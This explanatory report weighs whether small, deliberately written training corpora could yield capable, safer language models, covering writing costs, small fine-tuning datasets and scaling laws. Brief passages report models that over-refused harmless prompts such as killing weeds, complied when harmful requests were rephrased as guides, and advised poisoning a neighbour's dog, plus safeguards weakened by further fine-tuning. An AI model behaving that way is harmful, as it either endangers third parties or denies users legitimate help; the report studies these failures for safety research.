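# Could small, deliberately written training corpora yield language models that are both capable and safer?

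## What would it mean to train a model on a small, deliberately written corpus?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI coding assistants, get their abilities from text. Developers take most of that text, trillions of words, from the public web. It includes encyclopedia articles and physics lectures, but also racist abuse, fraud scripts and advice on making weapons. Developers filter out some of the bad material, then train the model to behave well despite what remains.

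Developers could instead train a model on a much smaller body of writing (a corpus) that people had written or chosen with its effects on the model in mind. The hope is that such a model would be safer and still useful. Whether that is reasonable depends a good deal on what "deliberately written" and "safer" mean, and people use both terms loosely.

### How developers make a language model

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English, a token averages about three quarters of a word. Other languages use more tokens per word. In *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a 12-word German sentence.

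The model outputs a probability for every token that could come next, given the tokens so far. In the textbook's example, the text so far is "so long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. To generate text, a program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text.

The model is a large network of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, a program feeds it a passage from the corpus, has it guess the next token in the same way, and shifts the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more likely. The error, called the loss, is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that token. With natural logarithms, the loss in the example is 0.82 if the passage went on with "all" and 1.11 if it went on with "the". The loss would be zero if the model had given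 the correct token a probability of 1.

Developers repeat this over the whole corpus and call the stage pretraining. The model picks up grammar and arithmetic without being taught them directly, because they help it predict the text. A model that can finish "The square root of 4 is" has learned a little mathematics. Jurafsky and Martin point out that the same process can teach a model to associate professors with men, if "he" often follows "The professor said that" in the corpus. The loss doesn't depend on whether a sentence is true or decent. Whatever is common in the corpus becomes more likely in the output, which is the basic reason to think the choice of corpus matters for safety.

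Pretraining produces a base model, which does little besides continue text. Jurafsky and Martin give an early example in which someone asked a model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, and the model output another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. That is a sensible continuation, since lists of such requests exist, but it is useless as an answer.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions paired with good responses, including refusals of illegal requests. In preference alignment, people or another model rank two responses to the same prompt, and developers train the model to favor the higher-ranked one. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for correct answers to problems that a program can check, such as mathematics.

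Much of the work of making models safe happens during post-training, after the model has already absorbed its corpus. Moving some of that work to the start is appealing, but it makes mistakes harder to correct. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with an advisory panel of experts nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, describes pretraining as weeks or months of computation on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A developer can redo post-training with fairly little computation, but changing the corpus means starting again.

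### How large a current corpus is

Companies that keep their models' weights private mostly do not publish what they trained on, so the best figures come from open projects such as Marin. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes the data for Marin's most recent large training run. The team began with 152 open datasets containing 18.71 billion documents and 25.25 trillion tokens, and removing duplicates cut 2.13 trillion tokens. The starting figure is not unusual, since Held puts the training text of recent open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) at 15 to 40 trillion tokens.

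English Wikipedia has over 5 billion words. Seets, Lieb and Smith (2026), in *Wikipedia at 25*, estimate that one person would need about 38 years to read it, which works out to 250 words a minute, day and night. At that pace, reading the Marin collection would take roughly 140,000 years.

Children learn language from far fewer words than large language models do. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, give an estimate of 2 to 7 million words a year, including overheard speech, or 24 to 84 million by age 12.

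| Body of text | Words | Tokens | How many would fit in Marin's starting collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A book of 100,000 words | 100,000 | 130,000 | 190 million |
| A 32-volume printed encyclopedia | 40 million | 53 million | 470,000 |
| Everything a child hears by age 12 | 24–84 million | 32–112 million | 225,000–790,000 |
| English Wikipedia | over 5 billion | about 6.7 billion | about 3,800 |
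| Marin's starting collection | about 19 trillion | 25.25 trillion | 1 |

The conversions assume three quarters of a word per token, which is high for a collection that includes computer code and many languages, so only the rough size of each number is reliable. Even so, the gap between a child and a language model is growing. Warstadt and colleagues put it at three or four orders of magnitude, and it is more than five based on the Marin figure.

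There is no agreed cutoff for a small corpus. The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition in training models on roughly as much text as a person encounters, sets its main limit at 100 million words. A corpus of 100 billion tokens would be as large as fifteen English Wikipedias, but only 0.4% of what Marin started with. Both are small in the sense that matters here, but the second is 750 times the size of the first, so a claim that is true of one may well be false of the other.

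### Three ways for a corpus to be deliberate

Developers could pay people to write the text. A commissioned corpus gives them the most control, because they can specify the subject, facts, tone and moral framing of every document, and send back what they don't like. They also know who wrote each page and on what terms, which nobody knows about most of the web. Developers have to pay for every sentence, though, which limits how much text they can commission.

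A curated corpus consists of existing text selected by stated rules. Its makers control which documents go in and how often the model trains on each one. The Marin team, for instance, sorted documents into 40 topics and five quality bands, then chose how heavily to draw on each of the 200 buckets. But curators can't control how the documents were written. If the only good explanation of some piece of chemistry is in a document that also contains an objectionable aside, they have to keep both, drop both or edit the document.

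Curation at scale also has to rely on automatic classifiers, which can be crude. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) ran a safety classifier over a web-based pool of about 1.15 trillion tokens. The classifier rated 77.4% of documents safe and 1.0% severe, its worst grade. In a check of 975 documents rated severe, only 2.7% were actually severe and 61% were benign. The false alarms included source code, records of who owns which web address, and safety data sheets. A developer who discarded everything rated severe would mostly discard harmless pages, including some that explain how to handle chemicals safely. The check covered only documents rated severe, so it doesn't show how much harmful text the classifier rated safe.

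A small, hand-picked corpus can still contain toxic text, even when its sources sound innocent. The BabyLM organisers built theirs from material such as speech to children, children's stories, film subtitles and recorded conversation. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* that this corpus was more toxic and hateful than the training text of larger models such as BERT, an influential language model from 2018, and they have released a cleaned version. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) describes a check of 200 flagged sentences in which the vast majority did contain slurs or aggressive language, so an oversensitive detector does not explain the problem here.

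The remaining option is synthetic text, which another language model writes or rewrites. The makers control its subject, form and tone through their instructions to that model, and they can produce as much text as their computing power allows. In a talk at AI Engineer (2026), a conference for software developers, a developer named Abdin explained that a human document may contain sound reasoning without setting out the steps, and that a generating model can write them down. Abdin presents synthetic text as a complement to human text, and it made up 13% of the pretraining mix for XS.2, the model discussed in the talk. That share came from a stock of synthetic text that had reached six trillion tokens, so a deliberately written corpus need not be small.

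Some developers go further and train only on synthetic text. *It's All Training* (2026) describes such models, whose corpus draws its facts from encyclopedic sources instead of a web scrape. It describes the risk of misuse as limited, both because of where the text comes from and because the models are small, with at most about a billion active parameters. It would be useful to know how much each reason contributes, because a model too weak to help a criminal would be safe in this respect whatever it was trained on.

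Makers of synthetic text have the least control over what the generating model brings to it. That model normally learned from the web, so its errors and habits can reach the new corpus even when no web page does. Most ambitious versions of the proposal rely on generated text despite this risk, because they need so much of it. *Why Aligning an LLM Is Hard and How to Make It Easier*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that developers will need a lot of synthetic text to make models capable anyway, and should also use it to work on alignment, meaning the effort to make models act in line with human needs and values. Its author expects AI to do much of the writing.

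In practice, a team can combine these options. For example, it can commission a few thousand documents, have a model write variations on them, and add a selection from the web. But evidence about one option can't be assumed to apply to another. If training on six trillion synthetic tokens succeeded, we would still know very little about what paid writers could achieve.

### What "safer" could mean

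A model could be safer because it lacks dangerous knowledge, such as how to grow a pathogen. Testers can check for such knowledge with exam questions. The advantage of this kind of safety is that clever phrasing can't extract knowledge the model doesn't have.

Harmful propensities are a model's tendencies to do things like insult people, flatter them, or help with a crime when asked. One common measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests in a test that a model goes along with. These propensities are separate from a model's knowledge, just as a toxicologist can know a great deal about poisoning without being inclined to poison anyone. Leaving virology out of a corpus should therefore do little to make a model less abusive, and leaving out abusive text should do little to reduce its knowledge of virology.

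Controllability is how easily and reliably developers can set a model's behaviour after pretraining. They can use further training or steering, which changes the model's internal activations (the numbers passing through the network as it runs) to push the output in a chosen direction. A base model could produce foul language after pretraining and still count as safer in this sense, if a modest amount of later work removed that language more thoroughly than it would in another model.

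The effects of such a corpus may not last if someone trains the model further. A school that adapts a model to teach mathematics may unintentionally weaken its safety training, an effect of what researchers call benign fine-tuning. Someone who downloads an open-weight model may deliberately try to remove its safeguards. Tamper resistance is the amount of further training needed to restore a missing ability or undo a safeguard. For open-weight models, it may matter more than anything else, because the developer cannot control what happens after release.

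Controllability and tamper resistance can conflict. If a developer can easily reshape a model, then presumably so can anyone who downloads it. A corpus might conceivably make good behaviour easy to strengthen and hard to remove, but that claim would need separate evidence.

### The two claims behind the proposal

The proposal depends on a model keeping enough capability without most of the web's text. How much is enough depends on the job, and a reading tutor for children needs less than an assistant that writes software. The best short reason for doubt is that Jurafsky and Martin list the amount of training text as one of three main factors that determine how well a model performs, along with the number of parameters and the amount of computation. Cutting the text by a factor of a hundred or more would probably make the model less capable.

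The fact that children learn to talk from under 100 million words is weaker evidence than it seems that a small corpus can produce a capable model. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) warns that such word counts can mislead, because people encounter language alongside objects, faces and events, while a model gets only the raw text. Those words also teach a child a language, not subjects such as tax law and organic chemistry, which people learn later through a lot of reading.

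The proposal also assumes that a model is safer if it hasn't seen harmful text. The argument is that pretraining never raises the probability of text that isn't in the corpus. But a model also needs some knowledge of harm to recognise it. Jurafsky and Martin note that models trained on data with toxic text filtered out produce somewhat less of it but are also worse at detecting it. A model that cannot tell a threat from a joke, or a scam from a sales letter, is poorly equipped to refuse to write threats or scams.

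## How much text could people be paid to write, and what have hand-written datasets achieved?

The obvious obstacle to commissioning a corpus is the cost. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates what it would cost to hire people to write, from scratch, as many words as were used to train each of 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. Kandpal and Raffel wanted to show how much unpaid work developers take from the web, and were not proposing that anyone commission a corpus.

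### What a commissioned corpus would cost

Kandpal and Raffel assume a fast writing speed and a low wage to avoid overstating the cost. They assume people write 30 words a minute, which is slow for typing but impossibly fast for writing, because it leaves no time for thought, research or correction. At that speed, their own paper would have taken about two hours to write, and they acknowledge in a footnote that it took considerably longer. The wage is $3.85 an hour, the median of the legal minimum wages in 167 countries.

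Thirty words a minute is 1,800 words an hour, so at $3.85 an hour, a word costs about a fifth of a cent. At three quarters of a word per token, a token costs about 0.16 cents. Multiplying this by the number of tokens in a corpus gives the cost of writing it.

Even at these prices, the text would have cost at least ten times as much as the training run for every model Kandpal and Raffel studied. (Their training costs cover hardware and energy, plus staff salaries where they had the data.) For GPT-4 the ratio was 300. They summarise the range as 10 to 1,000 times, although their figure for DeepSeek-V3 is 6,000. They also compared the cost of the text with the annual revenue of ten organisations that train large models. It exceeded a tenth of a year's revenue for eight of them, and a full year's revenue for three.

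Real writing costs far more than this floor price, at which 40 million words would cost $85,560. The 15th edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, which has about 40 million words, cost $32 million before printing. That is 80 cents a word, roughly 370 times the floor price. The edition first appeared in 1974, so the gap is even wider in today's money.

The table below applies both prices to corpora of different sizes. A person-year at the floor rate is 2,000 hours of non-stop typing. At the Britannica price, it is a year of a writer's or editor's time, at an assumed cost of $100,000. That implies 125,000 finished words a year, or about 500 per working day, which seems reasonable for researched and checked reference prose.

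| Corpus | Cost at the floor rate | Person-years at the floor rate | Cost at the Britannica rate | Person-years at the Britannica rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million words (the BabyLM limit) | $210,000 | 28 | $80 million | 800 |
| 1 billion tokens | $1.6 million | 210 | $600 million | 6,000 |
| 100 billion tokens | $160 million | 21,000 | $60 billion | 600,000 |
| 1 trillion tokens | $1.6 billion | 210,000 | $600 billion | 6 million |
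| 25.25 trillion tokens (Marin's starting collection) | $40 billion | 5.3 million | $15 trillion | 150 million |

The floor column is mainly useful for ruling out some corpus sizes. Nobody could buy usable text at a fifth of a cent a word, so a corpus that is too expensive at that price would be too expensive at any realistic price. The Britannica column is a better guide to what a developer would pay for text worth training on, though a corpus could also include dialogue or simple stories, which should cost less than encyclopedia articles.

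Labour is also a constraint, since a corpus of 100 billion tokens at the Britannica standard would occupy 60,000 writers and editors for ten years. Many would be tempted to have a chatbot do the work, and a developer who failed to catch this would pay human rates for synthetic text.

Developers seldom publish the cost of training a leading model, but Kandpal and Raffel cite estimates of tens of millions of dollars for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, with costs doubling every nine months. If a leading run cost $50 million at the start of 2023 and costs have kept doubling at that pace, one would now cost nearly $2 billion, though this is only an extrapolation. A billion tokens of Britannica-grade text would add about a third to the cost of such a run, and a hundred billion tokens would cost thirty times as much as the run itself.

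A developer with a frontier budget could pay people to write about as much text as a large library's reference section holds, which is far less than a modern pretraining corpus. Kandpal and Raffel suggest that researchers look for "price-optimal" models, which are trained with the best split of a fixed budget between text and compute. No one has worked out that split for commissioned text, and it depends on how much capability a model loses when the corpus shrinks.

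### What laboratories already pay people to write

AI companies spend heavily on human expertise. One of the largest suppliers is Mercor, an American company that hires professionals to help train and test models. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, up 70% on a year earlier, and about 91% of it came from companies that build foundation models. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) relays these figures from the news site The Information, which took them from a financial document. In November investors valued Mercor at $20 billion, according to *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026). The six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, according to a Forbes estimate cited in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*.

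Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, or roughly $410 million for those six months. At 80 cents a word, that would buy about 510 million words, or a tenth of English Wikipedia. The industry therefore has enough money for a small commissioned corpus, but is already spending it on something else. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), a company announcement, describes the business as training and evaluating models on real work, and the training it mentions is post-training. The contractors include lawyers, doctors, writers and researchers with doctorates, who reportedly judge models' answers. The boom is not evidence that laboratories have begun to commission pretraining text.

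Recruiters have advertised $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys to teach and grade models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), about a hundred times Kandpal and Raffel's wage. An attorney who finished 500 words an hour at that rate would cost 80 cents a word, the same as the Britannica price. Laboratories evidently think a small amount of expert work is worth this much when they add it to a model already trained on web text, and some experimental evidence supports that view.

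### Small datasets on top of web-trained models

The experiment closest in spirit to a deliberately written corpus dates from 2021, when GPT-3 was OpenAI's leading model. In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison considered training a model from scratch on text that reflects chosen values. They rejected the idea, partly because it is hard to find that much text and still ensure that it "echoes desirable behavior". Instead, they wrote a very small dataset and fine-tuned existing models on it, meaning that they briefly continued the models' training on the new text.

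"Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets" sets out eight categories of sensitive topics and the position a model should take on each. On human characteristics, for example, it should oppose unhealthy standards of beauty. The dataset has 80 questions, 70 on broad subjects such as history and technology and ten on categories where the model had done badly in an earlier round. A professional writer answered each in 40 to 340 words, following written guidelines. The dataset was about 120 kilobytes. At the Britannica rate, 80 answers of the maximum length would have cost about $22,000.

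Solaiman and Dennison fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. They scored the outputs with an automatic toxicity detector, and human raters who did not know which model had written each answer judged how well it matched the intended position. The fine-tuned models did better on both measures at every size. The largest model improved most, going from the highest toxicity of any size before fine-tuning to the lowest afterwards. On most tests of general ability, its fine-tuned version scored within one percentage point of the original.

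Polished prose alone might have produced some of this improvement, so Solaiman and Dennison also fine-tuned models on 100 snippets from books and Wikipedia. Those models scored between the original models and those trained on the 80 answers, which suggests that the content of the answers mattered. But among the words the models trained on the answers most often attached to different groups, some slurs had gone while new stereotypes had appeared, and smaller models still associated Muslims with terrorism. The toxicity tests also used only five questions per category, all on the sensitive topics the dataset was meant to address.

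In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried to produce a general assistant in the same way. They fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter base model, LLaMA, on 1,000 prompts with responses, about 750,000 tokens. The researchers wrote only 200 of these examples. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, and 50 from an existing dataset. Most of the set was therefore curated, although people often cite LIMA as a success for hand-written data.

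Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other models. They judged LIMA equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4 and in 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback. LIMA also did better than a version of the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 machine-written examples. In a separate test, a smaller model did better when trained on Stack Exchange answers filtered for quality than on unfiltered ones, but increasing the number of filtered examples from 2,000 to 32,000 brought no improvement.

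LIMA was first fine-tuned only on single-turn examples, and it often failed to follow long conversations. Zhou and colleagues then added 30 dialogues, ten they wrote themselves and twenty they adapted from Stack Exchange. The share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to one in 46. Thirty dialogues seem too few to teach a model to hold a conversation. It had probably learned the pattern from the millions of exchanges in its pretraining text, and the added dialogues made it use that pattern.

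Zhou and colleagues generalised this into the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. They proposed that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment, the later training that makes it an assistant, teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a fairly small set of examples should be enough for alignment.

LIMA's safety results were less impressive. Its 1,000 training examples included 13 in which the assistant refused all or part of a request and explained why. LIMA responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, including only six of the ten with malicious intent. It did worst when that intent was implicit. For example, when a user asked what to slip into a neighbour's dog's food so that the result would look natural, it recommended a drug and discussed how to give it.

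Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tested far more than thirteen examples in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*. They started with 20,000 general instructions and added between 100 and 2,000 examples of safe responses to harmful requests. The requests came from an earlier project in which hired workers had tried to provoke a model. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo turned the requests into instructions and wrote the responses, which the researchers checked, so these examples too were mostly synthetic text with human supervision.

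Without the safety examples, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model gave unsafe responses to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Adding 500 to 1,000 examples, around 3% of the mix, made its responses substantially less harmful and hardly changed its scores on standard tests of ability. But with 2,000 examples, the model also refused more than half of 50 harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill weeds. Models trained to refuse questions ("How do I break into a house?") were more likely to comply when the same request was phrased as an instruction to write a guide. These models seem to have learned partly from surface features of the requests, as one would expect if a few hundred examples mostly adjust the manner of a model's responses.

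### Has the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis held?

The most direct criticism came from *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024), by researchers at Scale AI, which sells training data and so has a commercial interest in the answer. They fine-tuned several families of base models on increasing numbers of examples for mathematics, coding, following instructions and multi-step questions. Mistakes of style and format levelled off after about 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning kept improving. Accuracy *P* grew roughly as *D* to the power 1/*b*, where *D* is the number of examples and *b* is a constant for each model and task, so every tenfold increase in examples multiplied accuracy by about the same factor. This held up to 10,000 examples, the most they tested, but it can't continue indefinitely because accuracy can't exceed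 100%.

They also found a problem with how LIMA's success had been measured. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3, a later Meta model with 8 billion parameters, on the LIMA examples, and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark. On the benchmark's test problems, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the other got 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared the two models' answers using LIMA's judging prompt, it rated the LIMA copy's better 84.4% of the time. A wrong answer can win a preference test by being friendly and well organised. Zhou and colleagues relied mainly on human judges, who may be harder to fool, but their main results were also based on preferences.

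In early 2025, two teams found that small datasets could improve reasoning far more than this criticism suggested. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 difficult questions and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking write out its reasoning for each. They selected 1,000 for quality, difficulty and variety, and used them to fine-tune Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 specialised chips. The model's score on AIME24, the 30 problems of a 2024 American mathematics competition for strong high school students, rose from 26.7% to 50%. It reached 56.7% when they also made the model keep reasoning by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop.

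Only 53.6% of the solutions in the final training set were correct, according to the paper's own grading. The model improved anyway, though solutions with so many errors would be a poor way to teach mathematics. Training therefore probably taught it to work through problems at length, using mathematics it had already learned.

*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reached 57.1% on the same competition with 817 examples and the same Qwen model. The solutions came from official answers, human experts and other models. Training on 100,000 less carefully chosen examples from another dataset lowered the model's score from 16.5%, by the team's own measurement, to 6.5%. Quality mattered more than quantity here. But both of these small datasets came from a long selection process that took considerable effort and computing. The LIMO team started with tens of millions of problems and used strong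 models to discard those that were too easy.

Neither result shows that a model stops improving after a thousand examples. Muennighoff and colleagues saw little gain from training on all 59,000 of their questions, but they report a score of 72.6% for a comparable model that the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned on 800,000 examples. They leave open whether 1,000 examples could match that score.

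The disagreement arose partly because words like "knowledge" and "superficial" are vague. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) replaced them with a quantity that researchers can estimate. For a task *T*, such as solving school mathematics problems, and a target score δ, the complexity *C*(*T*δ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches the target. If the program may also use a model with weights θ, the complexity becomes *C*(*T*δ | θ). The hypothesis is then that, for many useful tasks, *C*(*T*δ) is large but *C*(*T*δ | θ) is small, provided that θ comes from a pretrained model.

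Nobody can compute the length of the shortest possible program, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built short programs, whose lengths set an upper limit on it. Some contained only a prompt, while others contained compressed training examples or a compact set of changes to the model's weights. On GSM8K, a program of 4,358 bits, about as much information as 90 words of plain English, brought the open model Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. Without a program, the pretrained models they tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6%.

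This measure is also compatible with the critics' results. Longer programs usually reached higher scores, and for one small model, SmolLM3, the mathematics score levelled off only at a program length of about 6.2 gigabytes. A few hundred bytes can unlock considerable ability, but getting the rest can take millions of times more. After full post-training, however, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference, because the model could already do the task with minimal prompting. This is partly to be expected, since the post-training data included training examples for the same benchmarks.

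*Represented but misread* (2026) intervened on the internals of models before and after post-training, and its results show that post-training can change more than style, not always for the better. The models' representation of a text largely survived post-training, as the hypothesis would suggest. But in some models, including Google's Gemma 3, less of that information was available at the point where the model gives its answer. The change involved weights in the early layers, well before any formatting of the output, and it affected the quality of the model's judgments.

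On balance, only a weaker form of the hypothesis has held. Models fine-tuned on small datasets rely mostly on what they learned in pretraining, and a few hundred good examples are often enough to teach tone and format. The stronger claim that post-training adds almost nothing else has failed.

### Why small datasets do not replace pretraining

Every model in these experiments had already trained on a huge amount of text, most of it from the web, so getting a good assistant from 1,000 examples doesn't show that models need far less text than developers give them. LLaMA had trained on more than a trillion tokens before it was fine-tuned on LIMA's 750,000, which is about as much language as a child hears in one to three months. If the hypothesis is even roughly right, the abilities come from pretraining, which counts against replacing pretraining with a small corpus.

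Ye and colleagues tested this by training an older model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on their 817 examples. It has the same architecture and number of parameters as the newer one, but Alibaba had pretrained it on poorer data, particularly in mathematics and code. It scored 10.0% on AIME24, against 57.1% for the newer model, so the examples that were supposed to teach competition mathematics did little for a model that lacked the background. The two models had also been through different post-training, but the difference in scores is too large to dismiss.

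Vergara-Browne and colleagues also tried their methods without any pretraining, on a copy of Olmo3-7B with random weights, the state of a network before it has learned anything. Their best score on GSM8K was 1.1%, compared with 67.6% when they started from the pretrained version. On a test of following instructions, their best score was 26.6% without pretraining and 68.5% with it.

That is strong evidence against training a model on only a few thousand examples. It is much weaker evidence against a commissioned corpus of a billion tokens, which would be over a thousand times larger than LIMA and could include textbooks, stories and reference works. No one in these studies trained a model from scratch on such a corpus.

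The results also weaken one of the reasons for wanting such a corpus. A small set of well-written examples, costing less than a house, can do much to make a model avoid insults and decline to help with crimes. Spending $600 million to control all the pretraining text would make little sense if that were the only goal. But none of these datasets removed anything the model had learned from the web, and later training, even on harmless data, can weaken refusals added at the end. A better case for controlling pretraining text would have to rest on keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model or making its safeguards harder to remove.

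## How does capability depend on the amount of text?

A developer with a frontier budget could perhaps commission a billion tokens of good prose, about 1/25,000 of the text the Marin team started with. How much capability a model would lose by training on so little text depends partly on the text's quality and subjects. Researchers have studied the effect of quantity alone in great detail, and their results allow a rough estimate of it.

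### The scaling law

In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They summarised the results in a formula, often called the Chinchilla scaling law after a model they trained with its help:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵃ + *B*/*D*ᵇ

*L* is the loss on text the model has not seen, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from training runs. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and unlimited text, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. *A*/*N*ᵃ is the loss added by having a finite model, and *B*/*D*ᵇ is the loss added by having finite text. According to the formula, adding parameters does not reduce this last term, so it is the one to look at when judging a small corpus.

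Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce the constants. They didn't have the original data, so they reconstructed 240 of the results from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart. The original constants fitted these points badly, and Hoffmann's team confirmed why: their fitting program had stopped too early. The new estimate was

*L* = 1.8172 + 482.01/*N*⁰·³⁴⁷⁸ + 2085.43/*D*⁰·³⁶⁵⁸

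Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, about 20 per parameter. The formula gives it a size term and a data term of 0.08 each, so its limited size and limited text added about equally to its loss. With a billion training tokens instead, the data term would be 14 times larger.

| Training text | Data term | Probability of the correct token, as a share of its value with unlimited text |
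|---|---|---|
| 1 billion tokens | 1.06 | 35% |
| 100 billion tokens | 0.20 | 82% |
| 10 trillion tokens | 0.04 | 96% |

The last column is *e* raised to the negative of the data term. It is a geometric average over all the tokens in a text, so the model may do much better on some tokens and much worse on others.

Increasing the training text from 1 billion to 100 billion tokens cuts the loss by 0.87, but a further increase to 10 trillion cuts it by only 0.16. By this measure, most of the benefit of a web-scale corpus comes from its first hundred billion tokens. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to select a corpus from existing text, but a hundred billion tokens is a discouraging amount to pay people to write.

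The numbers are less certain than their decimal places suggest. Hoffmann's models trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, so every row except the middle one is an extrapolation. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) includes another fit to most of the same results, with a data exponent of 0.459 instead of 0.366. Its constants give data terms of 1.05, 0.13 and 0.015 for the three rows, while the original 2022 constants give 1.12, 0.30 and 0.08. The three versions nearly agree at a billion tokens but differ about fivefold at ten trillion. All three rely on the same DeepMind experiments, so their agreement at a billion tokens is not independent confirmation.

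The formula also works poorly when a model is very large for its corpus. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, some of which had losses up to 70% higher than models trained with similar computation. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 100 to 400 million tokens. Under the Chinchilla formula, cutting the corpus from 400 million to 100 million tokens should raise the loss by the same amount for every model, but it raised the loss more for larger models. They got a much better fit by putting the size and data terms inside one bracket, so that whichever resource is scarcer has more influence. A corpus of a billion tokens might therefore limit a very large model more than the table suggests.

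### What a difference in loss means

Models with lower loss usually perform better. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on 200 million tokens and found that those with lower loss also made fewer mistakes on average on three tests of science and everyday physical knowledge. But loss is an average over every token, including commas and words like "the", so the same reduction could come from getting slightly better at punctuation or much better at chemistry.

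Loss is only loosely linked to any particular ability. Xu and colleagues reduced the loss of their largest model from 3.347 to 3.317, but its accuracy on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, didn't improve. Its accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, rose from 45% to 55%. Guessing gets 50%, so the model only went from slightly worse than guessing to slightly better.

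Loss also depends on the text used to measure it. The constants above come from models trained largely on web text, which contains a lot of material that is hard to predict and not worth predicting. Clean explanatory prose would have different constants, probably including a lower *E*. A model trained only on such prose would be bad at predicting forum posts, which would raise its loss on web text without necessarily making it less useful. The law estimates how much loss rises with less web text, but not the effect of replacing web text with better text, which may yield a more capable model from the same amount.

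### How far repetition can stretch a corpus

Developers can train a model on the same text more than once. Each complete pass through a corpus is called an epoch, and most early large language models were trained for only one. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models to measure the effect of extra passes. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters made four passes through 44 billion tokens, and another of the same size made one pass through 178 billion. The first had a loss only 0.5% higher. Repeating text for up to about four passes also made no significant difference to scores on 19 language tasks.

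Beyond that, the returns fade. Muennighoff and colleagues assumed that each pass teaches a model a fixed fraction of what the previous pass taught it, about 94% by their estimate. Adding up the passes gives a geometric series, which they approximated as

*D*′ = *U* + *U* · *R*\* · (1 − *e*^(−*R*/*R*\*))

*U* is the number of tokens in the corpus, *R* is the number of passes after the first, and *D*′ is the amount of fresh text that would have the same effect. *R*\* is a constant they estimated at 15.39. When *R* is small, *D*′ is close to *U*(1 + *R*), so a repeated token helps nearly as much as a new one. As *R* grows, the exponential approaches zero and *D*′ gets close to *U*(1 + *R*\*), or 16.39 times the size of the corpus.

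| Passes through a 1-billion-token corpus | Tokens processed | Equivalent in fresh text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| 4 | 4 billion | 3.7 billion |
| 16 | 16 billion | 10.6 billion |
| 100 | 100 billion | 16.4 billion |
| No limit | No limit | 16.4 billion |

Repeating a billion-token corpus can therefore help a model at most as much as training on 16.4 billion tokens of new text. With the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, that would reduce the data term from 1.06 to 0.38. Commissioning the other 15.4 billion tokens at the Britannica price would cost over $9 billion. A hundred passes through the original billion would take less computation than training a model of the same size on one pass through a hundredth of Marin's collection.

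An ordinary training run may not reach that ceiling. After too many passes, a model starts to overfit, memorising its training text and getting worse at predicting other text. The formula leaves out this effect. Before estimating *R*\*, Muennighoff and colleagues removed outlying runs in which extra passes or parameters had done harm. Even then, the formula explained only about 78% of the variation among the remaining 182 runs.

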